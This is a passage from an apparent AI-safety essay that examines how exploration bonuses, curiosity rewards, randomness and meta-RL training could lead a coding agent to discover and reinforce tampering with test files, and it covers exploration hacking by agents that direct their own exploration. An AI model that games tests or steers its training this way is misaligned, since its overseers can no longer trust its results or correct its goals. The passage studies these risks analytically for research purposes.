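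This limit does not apply when the agent's dislike exists only in its action probabilities. A simple policy-gradient agent has no estimate to weigh against the bonus. Its low probability of tampering delays the bonus but does not reduce it. Suppose an act earns exactly the same task reward as repairing, and the agent chooses it once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose also that β and the learning rate are both 1, and that the algorithm subtracts a baseline equal to the reward for repairs. Each visit then raises the act's score, though by less each time. Ten visits raise its probability from 1 in 10,000 to about one half.

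The limit applies again if the act's task reward really is lower by c, because reinforcement makes the act less likely once the bonus falls below c. This never happens for the coding agent, because tampering has a higher task reward than repairing.

The first of those ten visits takes about 10,000 attempts on average, and the other nine take about 1,900 together. The bonus does not shorten the first wait, because this agent receives it only after acting. *#Exploration* (2016) explains that classic methods work the bonus into the agent's estimates before it chooses an action, while modern deep reinforcement learning slowly spreads the bonus from experience the agent has already collected. A count bonus can therefore send a planning agent directly to an act it has never tried, but it mainly makes a simple policy-gradient agent more likely to repeat acts it first tried by chance.

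### Counts in large environments

In a video game or a coding task, the agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice. Almost every state has a count of zero or one, and the counts say nothing about which states are new in any interesting way. Bellemare and colleagues therefore replace the count with a pseudo-count. They train a density model, which learns how probable each state is, and compare its output before and after one extra look at the current state. Call the two probabilities ρ and ρ′. If they came from real counting, with N̂ visits to this state out of n̂ in total, they would satisfy

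ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

Solving the two equations gives

N̂ = ρ · (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If observing a state once more raises the probability the model assigns to it from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model has already been trained on many similar states.

Bellemare and colleagues tested this on Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a road. Their agent alternated between long periods of waiting and crossing. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken only waited, because waiting and reaching the far side look partly alike.

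That small rise means ordinary experience can use up the bonus for an act the agent has never tried. If the density model treats changing a test file as just another edit, tampering starts with a high pseudo-count and a small bonus. If the model treats every new wording of the change as a different state, the agent can collect a new bonus for each one. *Approximate Exploration through State Abstraction* (2018) finds that some pseudo-count bonuses stay high for longer than true counts would justify, while others vanish much faster. The method in *#Exploration* uses a hash function to turn each state into a short code and counts the codes, so the hash function determines which states share a count. In practice, the limit of (β/c)² visits applies to whatever the method treats as one state.

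Some methods also restart the count. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) rewards an agent for visiting many places within a single game, and clears the record when a new game starts. If developers restarted a β/√N bonus this way, the limit would apply to each game separately. With β = 10 and c = 1, the agent could make 100 visits per game instead of 100 over all of training.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

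Curiosity rewards measure novelty by how badly the agent predicts what happens next. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compute the reward in three steps. One network, φ, turns each screen into a short list of numbers. A second network, f, predicts the list for the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action. The reward is the squared error of that prediction:

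‖f(x_t, a_t) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

The second network trains on everything the agent sees, so the reward fades once the consequences of an action become predictable. This may happen before the agent first tries an act it has been avoiding. A coding agent that has edited thousands of files may already predict the effect of editing a test file quite well, in which case the curiosity reward gives it little reason to edit one.

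The reward does not fade when the outcome is random. If a coin toss is recorded as 0 or 1, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time, however many tosses the agent has watched. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent stays in front of a screen of static. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the end. An agent without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel at random, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal after long training.

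A random outcome also removes the limit on visits. If tampering had unpredictable results, and the bonus from the lasting prediction error stayed above c, the bonus would permanently outweigh the value function's reduction in tampering's estimated value.

Random network distillation (RND) is designed to avoid this. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) take a network with fixed random weights and train a second network to reproduce its output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. It is high for unfamiliar states and falls as the second network trains on similar ones. The target depends only on the current screen, so there is nothing random to predict. After the agent has seen enough heads and enough tails, the error is low for both.

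This makes RND immune to a television that flips between a few pictures, but a television that never runs out of new pictures would still produce a new state, and a new bonus, at every step. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, therefore overstated the result when it announced that RND was "immune to the noisy-TV problem".

### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms full of traps, and its rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. The game became the standard test of novelty bonuses because agents without a bonus explore little of it. An agent that Bellemare and colleagues trained with pseudo-counts explored 15 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points. Burda and colleagues tested RND on this game and five others with rare rewards, comparing it with the same learning algorithm given either no bonus or a bonus for errors in predicting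 the next state.

| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-state prediction bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The best single run on Montezuma's Revenge visited all 24 rooms and scored 17,500. Agents trained on the bonus alone, without access to the game's score, found more than half of the rooms. The agent with the next-state bonus ended up going back and forth between two rooms, an example of the noisy-television problem. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could not tell whether its next step would take it through the door.

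Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) later reported less favorable results in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, which gave every bonus the same learning algorithm and the same amount of play. The newer bonuses did no better than pseudo-counts on Montezuma's Revenge. On five of six games with rare rewards, the bonuses scored about the same as epsilon-greedy, and on easier games they often scored worse. The RND bonus was tested without the other techniques from its original paper, which may explain part of the difference. These results are a reason not to judge a bonus's practical strength by its formula, but they concern scores, and an agent can visit many more unusual states without scoring any higher.

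### Dangerous objects and familiar deaths

In the RND paper, Burda and colleagues note that the agent often "keeps interacting with potentially dangerous objects" once it has collected all the game rewards it can reliably get. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers suggest that this might happen because dangerous states are hard to reach, and so are rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones. This fits how the count bonus works, since the states that a competent player spends the least time in keep their bonus longest. However, the researchers based their explanation on watching the agent play and did not test it.

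One of their design choices probably contributed. In their main experiments, the novelty part of the value function includes bonuses the agent expects in later games. Losing a life then only delays future novelty by the time it takes to get back. They argue that ignoring later games would make an agent too cautious to attempt a difficult jump toward a hidden room.

The curiosity study by Burda's other team seems to point the other way. Its agents learned to stay alive even though they received no game score and no signal that a game had ended. For such an agent, death is just another transition, "to be avoided only if it is boring". Death was usually boring because it sent the agent back to the start of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, a new game restored the full wall of bricks, while continued play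 produced arrangements the agent had not seen.

The two findings are compatible because the effect of a novelty bonus depends on how familiar the danger is and what comes after it. An agent that jumps over a skull and survives stays in rare states, while dying returns it to common ones. Similarly, if the coding agent receives an ordinary new task as soon as the tests pass, only the tampering itself is novel. If tampering gives the agent access to files and tools it has never used, the bonuses for those make tampering more attractive. Neither case depends on whether the experience would change the agent's aims. A curious agent may avoid a harmful experience, but only because it leads to familiar states.

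### When a bonus misleads

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) offers a general theory of such added rewards. It describes learning as a Bayes-adaptive decision process, in which the state includes both the agent's present situation and everything it has experienced so far. The agent starts with beliefs about which world it may be in, and it can in principle calculate the value of exploring. In the paper's example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where it can eat for a reward of 21. Going to a nearby bush carries a penalty of 5, and there is a 10% chance that the bush is the better food source. Whether the trip is worthwhile depends on how much the caterpillar could gain from what it learns.

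The value of a state can be split into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the present situation would be worth on the agent's initial beliefs alone, and the value of information is what the agent's experience adds to that. Novelty bonuses approximate the value of information, which common algorithms underestimate because they plan as if they will learn nothing more. A bonus misleads the agent when it does not match the real value. For example, an agent watching the noisy television gets a high bonus but learns nothing useful. A novelty bonus also ignores the value of opportunity, so it is as large for an unfamiliar cliff edge as for an unfamiliar field.

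Lidayan and colleagues then identify bonuses that do not mislead. These have the form

F(h_t) = γ · φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

where h_t is the whole history up to step t and φ, the potential, is any score of how desirable that history is. When the agent adds up its discounted bonuses over a lifetime, each φ that enters with a plus sign cancels against the same φ with a minus sign one step later. Only −φ(h₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does. They prove that this form is both necessary and sufficient to guarantee that the best way of learning with the bonus is also the best way of learning without it.

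Ordinary training evaluates a policy by what happens within an episode, so the potential at the end of the episode does not cancel. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus still becomes harmless in the long run if φ also has an upper bound and never falls during training. Such a φ must eventually level off, after which it gives no policy more than a negligible advantage.

They tested this on 100 levers, one of which paid a reward. With φ equal to the number of different levers tried so far, the agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, then settled on the right one. With a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls, it kept leaving the right lever to pull others for the bonus. In another test, a car had to build up speed in a valley to reach a flag at the top. A bonus for its current distance from the lowest point taught it to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus,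 while a bonus based on the greatest distance reached so far helped it reach the flag sooner.

They name count-based rewards as a natural member of the safe class. The number of distinct states visited qualifies in a finite environment, but the β/√N bonus fits less well, because N visits to one state earn a total of about 2β√N, which has no upper bound. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that the total from a pseudo-count bonus also grows without limit in a small environment with four possible observations. Whatever policy the agent follows, this happens even though the average bonus per step falls to zero.

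For an agent that avoids tampering, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It covers only the policy at the end of training. During training, a bonus for each new state still rewards the agent for tampering once, and the task reward can then reinforce the act. The guarantee also takes the task reward as the standard of what is good. Lidayan and colleagues say that a bonus resists reward hacking if the agent will not sacrifice task reward to collect it. Tampering earns more task reward than repairing, so it remains the best policy even under a bonus that fully meets this definition.

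### Curiosity in language models

Novelty is harder to measure in text, because nearly every long answer is unique. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried the hashing method from *#Exploration* on a model's written reasoning. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, hashed the list and counted the codes. Most answers fell into the same few codes or neighboring ones, so the counts did not distinguish different lines of reasoning. If tampering shared a code with honest repairs, it would get no larger bonus than they did.

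*Count Counts* (2025) still uses counts but estimates them with a coin-flipping network. Each time a state occurs, the method draws random values of +1 or −1, and the network learns to predict them. Its best prediction is their average. The average of N fair flips has an expected square of 1/N, so the size of the network's output indicates approximately how often it has seen similar states.

Dai and colleagues chose two other signals. The first is the average surprise of an answer's tokens under the model's own policy:

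B = −(1/T) · Σ ln π(token_t | everything before it)

where T is the number of tokens. Although they call this curiosity, it keeps no record of what the model has already tried. For answers of a fixed length, its average equals the policy's entropy per token, which makes it a close relative of an entropy term paid as reward.

Dividing by the length also dilutes the effect of rare decisions. A choice with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a surprise of 9.2, which adds 0.46 to the bonus in an answer of 20 tokens but only 0.018 in an answer of 500 tokens. A long program in which the agent tampers may therefore receive hardly more bonus than a long one without tampering, unless the wording of the tampering is also unusual.

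The bonus does favor tampering in one respect. Dai and colleagues prove that training with it gives more surprising correct answers a larger relative increase in probability than less surprising ones. They intend this to encourage unusual but valid solutions. Successful tampering passes the tests, so it would count as a surprising correct answer.

Their second signal is closer to a visit count. They train several value estimates on different random parts of the data and use the standard deviation of the estimates as the bonus. The estimates agree where the model has produced many similar partial answers and tend to differ where it has produced few. Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified linear setting this disagreement matches a standard count-based bonus. In their experiments, it fell steadily during training and was lower on training problems than on unfamiliar ones. An agent that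 has never tampered has no data on tampering, so this signal could give the first attempt a large bonus, although their method caps each bonus and reduces its weight over time. However, the estimates share most of one network and may agree about tampering by generalizing from other edits.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, compare answers with one another instead of with the past. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and each earns a bonus for how little its text, or its set of formulas, overlaps with the other seven. They write the bonus as a difference of potentials and state that it therefore cannot change the best policy. But the sum over a complete answer reduces to the diversity of the final text, which depends on what the model wrote. Lidayan and colleagues had to control this leftover term with an extra condition.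 When Hu and colleagues rewarded diversity in every answer, the model wrote ever longer texts and its accuracy fell, so their final method rewards diversity only in correct answers.

A bonus of this kind depends on how common an approach is among the current eight answers, so it does not fade with repeated visits. If answers of the same type differ by 0.2 on this measure and answers of different types by 0.9, a single tampering answer among seven repairs scores 0.9, and each repair scores 0.3. The advantage disappears when four of the eight answers tamper, since all eight then score 0.6. When more than four tamper, the bonus favors honest repairs because they are rarer.

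## How many unlikely steps away the avoided state lies

In the human-approval story, random exploration is unlikely to make the agent deceive anyone because deception takes too many steps. The same may be true of tampering. Suppose the coding agent has to find the test file, open it, change a check, save the file and run the tests, with four possible actions at each step. It uses epsilon-greedy exploration with ε = 0.1, so a tenth of its actions are random.

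A random action is equally likely to be any of the four, so the agent takes one particular unfavored action with probability 0.1/4, or 0.025. The chance of five such actions in a row is 0.025⁵, about 1 in 100 million, and each further step makes the sequence 40 times less likely. With one opportunity per episode, the agent has less than a 1% chance of tampering even once in a million episodes.

More randomness makes each step more likely, but the chance of completing the whole sequence still falls exponentially with the number of steps. At ε = 0.2, the chance of completing all five steps is about 1 in 3 million. An agent that acts completely at random, which is the limit of what an entropy term or a high temperature can produce, completes them once in 1,024 attempts on average. A sequence of 20 steps would still take it about a trillion attempts.

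The calculation assumes that the agent gets one opportunity per episode. If it could begin the sequence at any of 1,000 points, it would tamper about once in 100,000 episodes. The calculation also assumes that the agent's usual behavior undoes an incomplete attempt, for instance by closing the test file, and distance protects the agent only if this is true. Otherwise, each step would stay in place until the next one happened by chance, the waits would add up instead of multiplying, and five steps would take about 200 actions.

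*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto, 2020) shows this pull on an open grid where the agent's preferred path runs straight down. Even when half of its actions are random, the agent almost never leaves a narrow band around that path. The paper's remedy is to repeat each random action for a random number of steps. If one repeat in ten lasted at least five steps, an agent with no bonus would make five moves in the same unfavored direction about once in 400 tries. Repeating actions helps an agent cross a grid, but it would not help the coding agent much, because tampering takes five different acts.

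### Deep exploration

In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) call exploration deep when it considers both what an action reveals immediately and what it will allow the agent to learn later. Their example is a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left, and every move takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest at the bottom right holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1. Each move right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and a single move left puts the chest out of reach for that episode.

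With N rows, an agent that moves at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average, or about 1.1 quadrillion for 50 rows. (The paper's figure, "over a quintillion", would take 60 rows.) Epsilon-greedy action does no better, because the agent estimates that moving left, which has no penalty, is the better move.

An agent that seeks information only one step ahead also fails. Once it has learned which action moves it right, another move right incurs a penalty and provides no immediate information, so it stops. But an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds out otherwise will keep moving right, and it reaches the chest within N episodes. To reduce the number of episodes from 2^N to N, the agent therefore has to take several steps that are worthless in themselves because of what lies at the end.

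Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, tested this on a chain of N states. The agent starts near the left end, where it can collect a small reward, and has to keep moving right to reach a larger one. They give a lower bound of 99 + 2^(N−11) episodes for any method that does not explore deeply. At N = 22 and above, the bound exceeds the 2,000 episodes in each run.

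Their method trains several value functions on the same experience, picks one at random at the start of each episode, and follows it to the end. It was the only method they tested whose learning time grew gradually with the length of the chain. A version that picked a new value function at every step did not scale this way, although it chose from the same estimates. Random choices can therefore lead an agent to distant states if it sticks to each choice for long enough.

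### How a bonus reaches back

A novelty bonus can give the agent a reason to keep going. The value function propagates the bonus back from state to state, like any other reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step of distance reduces the bonus's value by only 1%.

| Steps to the avoided state | Chance per attempt, ε-greedy | Share of the bonus left at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 40 | 99% |
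| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 95% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 90% |
| 50 | 1 in 10⁸⁰ | 61% |

Suppose the agent expects to lose 0.4 in reward by taking the route to tampering, which ends in a bonus of 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonus is worth 0.475 from five steps away, so the agent sets out. The bonus exceeds the loss from up to 22 steps away. A shorter planning horizon restores some protection. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is worth only 0.295 from five steps away, which is less than the loss.

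Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, prove that this works for an algorithm that keeps a table of action values Q. After taking action a in state x, receiving reward r and arriving in state x′, the agent updates

Q(x, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, a) + α · [r + V(x′) + b]

where b is a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits. Because V(x′) already contains the bonuses available further on, each update passes them back one step. Jin and colleagues compare algorithms by regret, the total reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. With epsilon-greedy exploration and estimates that start at zero, regret can keep growing in proportion to the number of steps until that number reaches about A^(H/2), for A actions and episodes of H steps. With the bonus, regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, and no term is exponential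 in H.

A value function can pass a bonus back to earlier states only if it already contains that bonus, and an agent that has never tampered has never received the bonus for tampering. Jin and colleagues solve this by starting every estimate at the highest possible value, so that untried actions look valuable. Neural networks do not preserve these initial estimates, because training on familiar actions also changes the estimates for unfamiliar ones.

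*Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (Rashid, Peng and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two actions that give rewards of 0.1 and 1. The agent's estimates for both start at zero, and it always takes the action it rates higher. If it takes the worse action first, its estimate for that action rises above zero and it never tries the other. Adding a bonus to the reward makes this worse, because only the action already taken receives it. For the coding agent, such a bonus would at first strengthen the habit of repairing.

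Their solution adds the bonus when the agent compares actions:

Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C/(N(s, a) + 1)^M

An action the agent has never taken has N = 0 and gets the full bonus C. M sets how fast the bonus fades. On a chain of 100 states, an agent with a count bonus only in its reward could not reliably find the goal, but the agent that used Q⁺ did. In a maze with a single reward, the Q⁺ agent and its variants found the goal, and every competing method failed.

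A bonus in the reward can still shorten the distance if the states along the way are new too. Once the agent has opened the test file by accident and received a bonus for it, it can go back on purpose, and then it is only one random action from the next step. The total wait is now the sum of the waits for each step, as it was when each step stayed in place. But the bonus has to last for enough visits, because the next step has a chance of only 1 in 40 per visit. With a β/√N bonus and a loss of c in reward per trip, the agent makes about (β/c)² visits before the bonus no longer outweighs the loss. Six visits give it a 14% chance of taking the next step, and 100 visits give it a 92% chance.

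### Rewards along the way

The task's own rewards can do the same. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied 155 games and grid puzzles small enough to calculate the best policy exactly. In about two-thirds of them, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action that would earn the most reward if it behaved randomly from then on. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the amount of random exploration needed grows exponentially with an "effective horizon", roughly the number of steps an agent must search before the rewards from random play reliably show which action is best. In most of their environments, this horizon was far shorter than the whole game.

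A long route to tampering may therefore have a short effective horizon. If reading the tests helps the agent make honest repairs, training will reinforce reading them, and the agent will regularly be one step closer to changing them. The figure of 1 in 100 million applies only if no step before the last is rewarded.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained language models to produce a particular film quotation to measure how much partial rewards matter. When only the complete quotation earned a reward, a model that began by producing it 3.5% of the time ended at 99.9%. Another that began at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced it at the start never learned to. These were different models, so the starting rate may not explain the whole gap. But when Clay and colleagues rewarded the model that began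 at 0.5% for text that came close to the quotation, its rate rose to nearly 50%.

### One unlikely decision in a language model

The quotation also shows why counting words or tokens is a poor way to measure distance in a language model. It has 14 words. If each were chosen at random from 150,000 tokens, the chance of producing it would be about 1 in 10⁷², yet the first model produced it once in 28 attempts. After the first few words, the rest were easy to predict.

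The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Suppose one way of tampering takes 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10, for a total probability of 1 in 10²⁰. Another way begins with a decision that has a probability of 1 in 1,000, followed by 200 tokens that each have a probability of 0.999. It is about ten times as long, but the model produces it about once in 1,200 attempts. The model can already edit a file, so this second way is unlikely almost entirely because the model rarely decides to edit the wrong one. Similarly, the Countdown model could finish solutions that it rarely started.

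Researchers can test how often a single token decides an outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes resampling the rest of a text from each token in turn and looking for places where the outcome changes. *Forking Fast* (2026) describes a typical pattern in which the mix of likely outcomes stays nearly constant over long stretches and then shifts abruptly, sometimes after one token.

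*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained model's most likely token differed from the original model's at only 1% to 4% of positions, and it was usually the original model's second most likely token. Replacing just those tokens gave the original model the trained model's accuracy. This was guaranteed, because the procedure reproduces the trained model's own answer, but it shows how few changes are enough. Random replacements did not improve accuracy, so random exploration still has to find the right alternative. In a long answer, 1% to 4% can be dozens of tokens, so an outcome that depends on a single token is the extreme case.

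Raising the temperature increases the probability of a long sequence less than its effect on the first decision suggests. In the 201-token example, a temperature of 1.5 raises the probability of that decision from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. It also lowers the chance of completing the other 200 tokens from 82% to 14%, even if each token has only one alternative. Overall, the model tampers once in about 740 attempts instead of once in 1,200. If the higher temperature applied only to the decision, the model would tamper once in about 120 attempts.

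Some methods treat uncertain tokens differently. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that half of the tokens in a model's mathematical reasoning had an entropy below 0.01, while the most uncertain fifth had an entropy above 0.672. Raising the temperature for that fifth gave much better results than raising it for the rest, where a higher temperature could produce nonsense. But a decision that the model makes the same way 999 times in 1,000 has an entropy of about 0.008, so this method would affect the agent's avoidance only if the agent were already unsure.

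High entropy does not reliably identify decisions either. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) points out that entropy can be high because two words with the same meaning are about equally likely, and *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are used to plan the solution. Developers would get a better measure of how far away tampering is by supplying the opening words of a tampering attempt and counting how often the model continues it.

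### Whether a bonus can cross the distance in text

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) defines distance for a language model as the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the optimal policy almost always tampers and the reference policy does so once in 10,000 attempts, the ratio is about 10,000, and ordinary sampling needs roughly that many answers to find the reward.

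They prove that deliberate exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need a reward score. But in the worst case, any algorithm that can only sample from the model must still generate a number of answers that grows with the ratio, up to a limit set by the KL penalty. A novelty bonus doesn't remove the distance in this setting, because the model has to write an answer before the bonus can reward it. Exploration that restarts from partial answers is an exception. Under further assumptions about the value function, the computation it needs depends on the ratio for single tokens instead of whole answers. For the 20-token route, the relevant ratio would fall from as much as 10²⁰ to about 10.

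The human-approval story's premise about distance therefore holds for epsilon-greedy action, entropy terms and temperature if the avoided act takes several unlikely steps, nothing rewards the steps in between, and the agent's ordinary behavior leads it back. The premise fails for a novelty bonus when the agent plans ahead and treats untried acts as promising. A bonus given only for acts already tried is less dangerous, but it can still lead the agent there in stages. Even under plain sampling, language models are less protected than the length of a hack suggests, because a model that already knows how to carry out the hack may be a single decision away from it.

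## When the agent directs its own exploration

In the human-approval story, clever exploration never leads the honest agent to deceive anyone, because the agent uses its own values to judge what is worth trying. With novelty bonuses, by contrast, the designers fix in advance what counts as interesting. But a capable agent can also explore on its own initiative, the way a person reads a manual or runs an experiment to get something done. Whether its early values protect it therefore depends on who controls the exploration and what the agent explores for.

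### Across episodes and within them

Training divides experience into episodes, such as one game or one coding task. Exploration across episodes is variation in what the agent does from one episode to the next, which lets the training algorithm learn which behavior earns reward. Exploration within an episode is the agent's own investigation of its present situation, as when the coding agent reads an unfamiliar file before editing it. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah introduced these terms while criticizing an essay by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who later built an account of safe exploration on the distinction.

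In that essay Hubinger argued that exploration is usually a means to an end. An agent with a goal has reason to gather information that helps it reach that goal, and even to accept training that makes it better at doing so. But it has no reason to find out whether the goal is the right one. Hubinger's example is an agent that has learned to look for a green arrow in a maze, although its developers wanted it to reach the end of the maze. In a larger maze the agent will explore to find the arrow, but it won't try both the arrow and the end to see which was the right goal. Hubinger calls the search for better ways to reach a goal "capability exploration" and the search for the right goal "objective exploration". If an agent with a mistaken goal does only capability exploration, it gets better at pursuing that goal without correcting it.

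The same reasoning keeps an honest coding agent from tampering. Suppose it has 1,000 tasks ahead and thinks there is a 1% chance that tampering would work, and that one attempt would settle the question. If the agent wanted reward, it should try. The attempt lowers its expected reward on that task by about 0.59, because it gives up a repair worth 0.6 for a 1% chance of 1. But if tampering works, the agent gains 0.4 on each of the other 999 tasks, so with a 1% chance of success, the information adds about 4 to its expected reward. An agent that wants working programs would give up the same repair and learn nothing that helps it write one, so it has no reason to tamper, however many tasks remain.

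Self-directed exploration also protects bad aims. An agent that wants to pass tests will explore ways of passing them, and objective exploration might correct it. But objective exploration could harm the honest agent if that agent treated reward as evidence of what its developers want. The agent would then tamper as an experiment, and the reward of 1 would be evidence for the wrong goal. Asking the developers would be safer, and Shah notes more generally that human input can replace exploration where it supplies the same information.

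Shah's main objection was that the agent normally does not control exploration across episodes. People wrote the rules for epsilon-greedy action, entropy terms and random network distillation. These methods work because they gather useful information, but the agent does not weigh that information or decide where to look. Its goals can direct only the exploration within an episode, and Shah pointed out that this is already common. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, would check the health of a powerful monster because its training had varied such details from game to game.

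Hubinger accepted the distinction but kept part of the claim, suggesting that an agent aware of its own training would have reason to explore across episodes too. Shah disagreed, at least for ordinary deep reinforcement learning, which optimizes reward within each episode and so does not train a policy to give up reward in one episode to get more in the next.

Shah's objection refutes the story's second premise when a rule chooses actions or adds exploration bonuses regardless of the agent's values, but not when the agent plans its own exploration.

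### When training teaches the agent to explore

In language-model training, the two kinds of exploration are hard to separate. If developers sample at temperature 1 and add no exploration bonus, exploration across episodes comes only from the model's own probabilities, which gives the model an opportunity for exploration hacking.

Hubinger points out that leaving exploration to the policy makes safety harder to check. If a policy is safe without exploration, adding random actions is safe on average as long as the environment can tolerate them, which developers can check with ordinary engineering. But once a single network has learned both to explore and to pursue the task, developers can no longer check the two separately.

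Training can also reward exploration that pays off only in a later episode. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, give a model up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next one. Training credits each action with the reward from its own attempt and, at a discount, from later ones. Over three attempts with rewards g₀, g₁ and g₂, the total is

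G = g₀ + γ · g₁ + γ² · g₂

Suppose each of the coding agent's repairs has a 60% chance of success, and the agent stops once it succeeds. With γ at 0.9, trying up to three times is worth 0.6 + 0.9 · 0.4 · 0.6 + 0.81 · 0.16 · 0.6, or about 0.894. If the agent could instead spend the first attempt studying the program and be certain of a correct repair on the second, that would be worth 0.9, which is slightly better. With γ at 0.6, studying first is worse, because it is worth 0.6 and trying up to three times is worth about 0.779.

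Jiang and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with the same model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The percentages are the shares of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop simulates online shopping.

| Task | Ordinary training, one attempt | Cross-episode training, one attempt | Ordinary training, three attempts | Cross-episode training, three attempts |
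|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

On two of the three tasks, the new method did worse at first and much better by the third attempt, as we would expect if the model used early attempts to gather information. Exploration may not account for all of the gain. When the model could see its earlier attempts but not its reflections on them, success on Sokoban fell to 34.8%, below ordinary training, so learning to use the information also matters a great deal. Training took about twice as long because the attempts had to run one after another.

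This agent plans its own exploration, but training reinforces that exploration according to the reward over all its attempts. If the coding agent reads the test file on its first attempt and tampers on its second, reading the file gets credit for the tampering. At γ = 0.6 that credit is 0.6, the same as for an honest repair made immediately. An honest agent might at first read tests to write better programs, but training rewards any use of what it finds.

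Developers may not need to aim for exploration. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a language model to estimate the rewards of its actions, with no bonus for novelty. In one test, it chose among three levers whose payoffs stayed the same for 30 episodes on average. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.70, compared with 0.50 for an epsilon-greedy policy. When the payoffs changed after every episode, so nothing it learned was useful later, it scored 0.04, indistinguishable from random choice. It also did no better than random when its memory was too short.

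The model still explored the levers when training gave it no credit for reward in later episodes. It had learned to act unpredictably when it had little experience and more consistently as it gained more, much as if it were sampling from its beliefs. This is an exception to the argument that a policy will explore for the sake of later episodes only if training rewards it for doing so. But in a small grid with holes to avoid, removing the credit lowered the model's score from 0.67 to 0.41.

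In these experiments, the model learned to direct its own exploration at test time, but all its training data came from actions chosen uniformly at random by a rule that people wrote. An agent trained this way could not have used its values to keep any action out of its training data.

Current models can also look for a goal when that is their task. *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments* found that, in a simple setting, the best models gathered information about a hidden, unchanging reward function with near-optimal efficiency. Objective exploration would need this ability, but the result doesn't show that a model which already has a goal would use it to question that goal.

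A researcher who worked on Safety Gym, a set of training environments with hazards to avoid, expects the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually, since people learn without them. Hubinger agreed that the two kinds of exploration would then merge, and thought this made the original worry worse, because an agent that controls all its exploration would by default use it only for its present goal. Shah replied that even without episodes, it will still matter whether training rewards a given piece of exploration. Asking whether training rewards the exploration is more useful than asking who chose the action, because it also applies to an agent that has learned to explore for reward.

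### "Try new things in case they're good"

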